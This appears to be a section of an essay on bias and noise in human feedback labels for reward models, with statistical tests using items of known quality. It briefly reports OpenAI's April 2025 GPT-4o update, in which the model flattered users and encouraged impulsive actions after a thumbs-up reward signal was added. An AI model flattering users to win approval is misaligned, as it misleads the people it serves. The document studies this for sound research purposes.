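In March 2015, the marketplace began publishing averages of the private scores. It updated a freelancer's average only after five new ratings, so freelancers usually couldn't tell who had rated them badly. The private scores nevertheless started to rise, while the scores predicted from employers' comments hardly changed. Filippas and colleagues conclude that the private scores rose because employers didn't want to harm freelancers' prospects, although freelancers may also have pressed them for higher scores once those scores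 mattered.

Employers raised their scores when the scores began to have consequences. They seem to have done so out of kindness, but that kindness still made them want a higher score than the reader would have. Comparing the scores before and after this change resembles the test for a stake suggested at the start, which compares labels that have consequences with labels that don't.

Biased ratings can still be very informative when there are many of them. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023) fitted a model to data from eBay, where buyers tend not to report bad experiences. In their simulations, a reader could tell a good seller from a bad one with over 95% accuracy after 25 transactions, which produced about 17 ratings. The model has only two types of seller, and some of its parameters come from a survey of online shoppers. Reward models rarely get 17 labels on the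 same response, so they would have to combine labels on similar responses to benefit.

### Feedback on AI products

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made the model noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It did not say how much of the effect came from the ratings.

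Before the release, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because its other evaluations looked good and the users who tried the model liked it. These user trials relied partly on thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences, so they could not show whether users were rewarding the wrong behaviour.

The incident shows that users' ratings can favour something the developer doesn't want, but not that users were trying to steer the model. Someone who clicks thumbs-up on a flattering answer may only be reporting that they enjoyed it. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On this account, the problem was that OpenAI treated users' honest reports of whether they liked a response as a measure of whether it was good for them.

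Paid annotators' labels can be unreliable for a different reason, which is that the same person may rate similar material inconsistently. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where one person had rated very similar material more than once on a 100-point scale. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of these pairs in one dataset and 36% in the other. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request in different words.

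Attention checks didn't screen out inconsistent annotators, and demographics and politics explained little of the inconsistency. These annotators more likely lacked a settled opinion than acted strategically, since it is hard to see what anyone could gain by rating a greeting 10 one day and 100 another. They also gave lower harm ratings on average, perhaps because random answers pull the average for very harmful requests towards the middle of the scale.

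A consistent rater can still be biased. A rater who always adds 0.12 to the true quality would give a repeated item the same score every time. Repeated items measure noise, but measuring bias requires comparing the labels with something outside them.

### Why labels alone don't reveal bias

Suppose a rater scores a response 0.82. The rater may be honest and the response's true quality 0.82, or the true quality may be 0.70 and the rater may have added 0.12. The true quality may even be 0.18, if the rater reverses the scale. We can't tell which explanation is right by collecting more labels from the same rater, because each is consistent with all the labels if we assume different qualities for the responses.

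Armstrong and Mindermann proved a general version of this point in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). An observer who sees only people's behavior can explain it with many combinations of preferences and departures from rationality. Choosing the simplest combination doesn't solve the problem, because some badly wrong explanations are about as simple as the right one. For instance, an observer could assume that whatever people do is exactly what they want to do. A developer who treats every label as the truth makes a similar assumption about raters.

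*Users as Annotators* gives an example with binary labels in which a user chooses model A's response over model B's 60% of the time. The user may be fully attentive, with A better in 60% of cases. Or A may always be better, and the user may judge carefully only 20% of the time and otherwise choose at random, which also gives 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60%. The study suggests having experts label a few tens of comparisons to find out how often A is really better, and then using that rate to estimate users' attentiveness.

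Comparing raters with one another measures only the differences between their biases. If one rater's scores average 0.12 more than another's on the same responses, their biases differ by 0.12, but either could be the unbiased one. If all the raters add 0.12, they agree perfectly and the comparison doesn't reveal the bias.

### Two hundred items with known answers

A developer can get the missing information by including responses whose quality it already knows. It may have run the code, checked the facts or had several trusted people grade the response. Suppose it gives a rater 200 such items, spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 1, and fits a straight line:

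label = intercept + slope × true quality + noise

The slope is how much the label rises when the true quality rises by 1, and the intercept is the label the line predicts for a worthless response. The next table gives the expected results for four raters, ignoring sampling error and any cut-off at the ends of the scale. The noise in the first two rows has a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Rater | Slope | Intercept | Correlation with true quality |
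|---|---|---|---|
| Honest but noisy | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| Adds 0.12, equally noisy | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| Three-label partition for b = 0.05, no noise | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Labels at random, averaging 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

With 200 items, the standard error of a correlation near zero is 1/√199, or about 0.07. It is smaller for strong correlations, about 0.02 for the first two raters. With this much noise, the standard error is about 0.05 for the slope and 0.03 for the intercept. An intercept of 0.12 is about four standard errors from zero, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

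#### A constant shift

The second rater's labels contain as much information as the first's, and the developer can correct them by subtracting 0.12. The correction works less well near the top of the scale, where the rater has no room to add 0.12. The developer should leave the best items out when fitting the line, because their capped ratings would flatten it.

The intercept measures how much the rater exaggerates, which may differ from the bias, b. For example, the rater described earlier, who thinks half of all learners are naive, would exaggerate by twice the bias, so an intercept of 0.12 would mean a bias of 0.06. The developer can correct the labels it already has without knowing how the intercept relates to the bias, but that relationship affects what the rater will do next.

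A shift may also come from leniency alone. The developer could check by dividing the items according to the rater's suspected interest. For a financial adviser, 100 items might refer the client to a professional and 100 might not. If the average shift is 0.12 in both groups, the adviser is probably lenient. If it is 0.12 for referrals and zero for the rest, the adviser more likely has a stake in referrals, but may sincerely overvalue them. The standard error of the difference between the groups is about 0.03. The study of analysts' ratings and forecasts used the same logic, looking for a bias that appeared only where analysts benefited from it.

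#### Steps

The developer should plot the labels as well as fit a line, as the third rater shows. This rater uses only three labels, which would appear in a plot as three flat steps. The fitted line's slope of 0.81 and intercept of 0.10 look like a moderate shift and some compression of the scale.

An honest rater on a five-point scale also produces steps, so the developer has to compare their widths. Honest steps might each cover a fifth of the range, or 40 items, whereas each Crawford–Sobel step is 4b wider than the one below, where b is the rater's bias. In this example, the Crawford–Sobel steps would hold about 27, 67 and 107 items. The increase of about 40 items per step is a fifth of the range, so 4b is 0.2 and b is 0.05. A rater who is merely reluctant to criticize could also have a narrow bottom step, so widening steps suggest a Crawford–Sobel partition but don't prove one.

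The developer should replace each label with the average true quality of the items that received it, rather than subtract a constant, which wouldn't repair these labels. The 27 items in the smallest group are enough to estimate that group's average to within about 0.01.

#### No slope

A slope of zero means that the labels don't rise with quality. If the measured correlation is within 0.14 (two standard errors) of zero, the developer can't rule out that the labels are uninformative. Discarding them would lose little, because even a true correlation of 0.14 would explain only 2% of the variance in quality. By contrast, the messages from the students in Los Angeles and Taiwan had a correlation of 0.39 with the truth when theory predicted none. In a test of this size, that correlation would be more than five standard errors from zero.

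Labels can also be useful when their overall correlation is zero, because a rater might be honest on one subject and reverse the scale on another. The developer should measure the correlation separately for each subject, but with only 50 items on a subject, the standard error doubles to 0.14.

#### Errors in the answers

All of these calculations treat the developer's answers as correct. Random errors in those answers flatten the slope. If the variance of the errors is a tenth that of true quality, an honest rater's slope falls from 1 to 0.91, and the developer might wrongly conclude that the rater is compressing the scale. If the developer's graders themselves favour long answers, an unbiased rater will seem biased against them. For matters of taste, the test can measure only how far raters depart from the developer's judgment.

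### Raters who recognise the test

A rater who can recognise the test items may answer those honestly and bias the rest. The developer would then measure a slope of 1 and an intercept of zero for a rater whose other labels are all 0.12 too high. If the rater recognises only half of the test items, the average shift on the test will be 0.06 instead of 0.12. Paying raters for accuracy, as some schemes described earlier do, would give them more reason to look for the test items.

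The simplest defence is for the developer to let the rater label an ordinary batch, then draw 200 responses from it at random and have trusted staff grade them. While labeling, the rater can't tell which responses will be graded. Grading costs more this way because the developer can't reuse one set of staff grades for every rater.

Another check compares the rater's average label on planted test items with their average on ordinary work. If the test items and ordinary work come from the same pool of responses, the two averages should be nearly equal. With 200 test items, 2,000 ordinary labels and the noise assumed above, the standard error of the difference is about 0.026, so a rater who adds 0.12 only to the ordinary labels would be easy to detect.

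Ordinary users are harder to test because, as *Users as Annotators* notes, they write their own prompts, so platforms can't plant questions with known answers. The paper instead has two models of unequal strength answer each prompt, and infers how attentive a user is from how often they prefer the stronger model's answer. This can identify people who click at random, but an attentive user who rewards flattery could pass if the stronger model also flatters more. Grading a sample of users' conversations afterwards would be a better test for bias, if privacy allows it.

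### Raters who react to the correction

A correction can also change the behaviour it is meant to correct and set off the exaggeration race described earlier. Similarly, private scores on the freelancers' marketplace began to inflate soon after the marketplace started using them.

The developer can find out by measuring the shift again. Suppose it tells a rater that it will subtract 0.12 and then grades another 200 responses. If the rater was generous out of habit, the shift should still be about 0.12. If the rater wants a particular reward and understands the correction, the shift should rise to about 0.24. The standard error of the change is about 0.02, so the two cases are easy to tell apart.

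This second measurement is better evidence of strategy than the first, because the rater has responded to the learner's rule. But a stable shift doesn't prove that the rater has no stake. The rater may not have understood the announcement, or may have kept to an old habit, as people in the ultimatum experiments did after their training role ended. A developer that wants only to correct the labels, without learning why they are biased, could apply the correction after the contract ends, when the rater can no longer respond.

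### Choosing what to do with the labels

The results support one of four decisions.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Slope near 1 and average shift within about 0.03 of zero | Use the labels as they are |
| Slope near 1 and a clear shift that stays the same after a correction | Subtract the shift |
| Widening steps, crowding at the top, or a shift that grows after a correction | Ask a coarser question |
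| Correlation within 0.14 of zero on every subject tested | Drop the rater |

Small errors do little harm to the first decision. An undetected shift of 0.03 adds 0.0009 to the average squared error, about 1% of the error from having no labels. If the developer uses the labels only to compare responses in which the rater has an equal stake, even a large shift cancels out and needs no correction.

Coarsening means asking only for distinctions that the rater reports reliably. The rater with three steps could use three labels, each with its own learned reward. If scores cluster near the top of the scale, the developer could ask which of two matched responses is better, since a ranking can separate two responses that would both get the top score. A coarser question won't make a biased rater reveal more, but it prevents the learner from treating a difference between 0.85 and 0.95 as meaningful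 when it isn't.

Developers should drop a rater only as a last resort. Labels that have a correlation of 0.39 with quality explain 15% of its variance, so they are worth keeping at a low weight if the developer has few others. Removing many raters can also change whose views the model reflects, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators improves a reward model.
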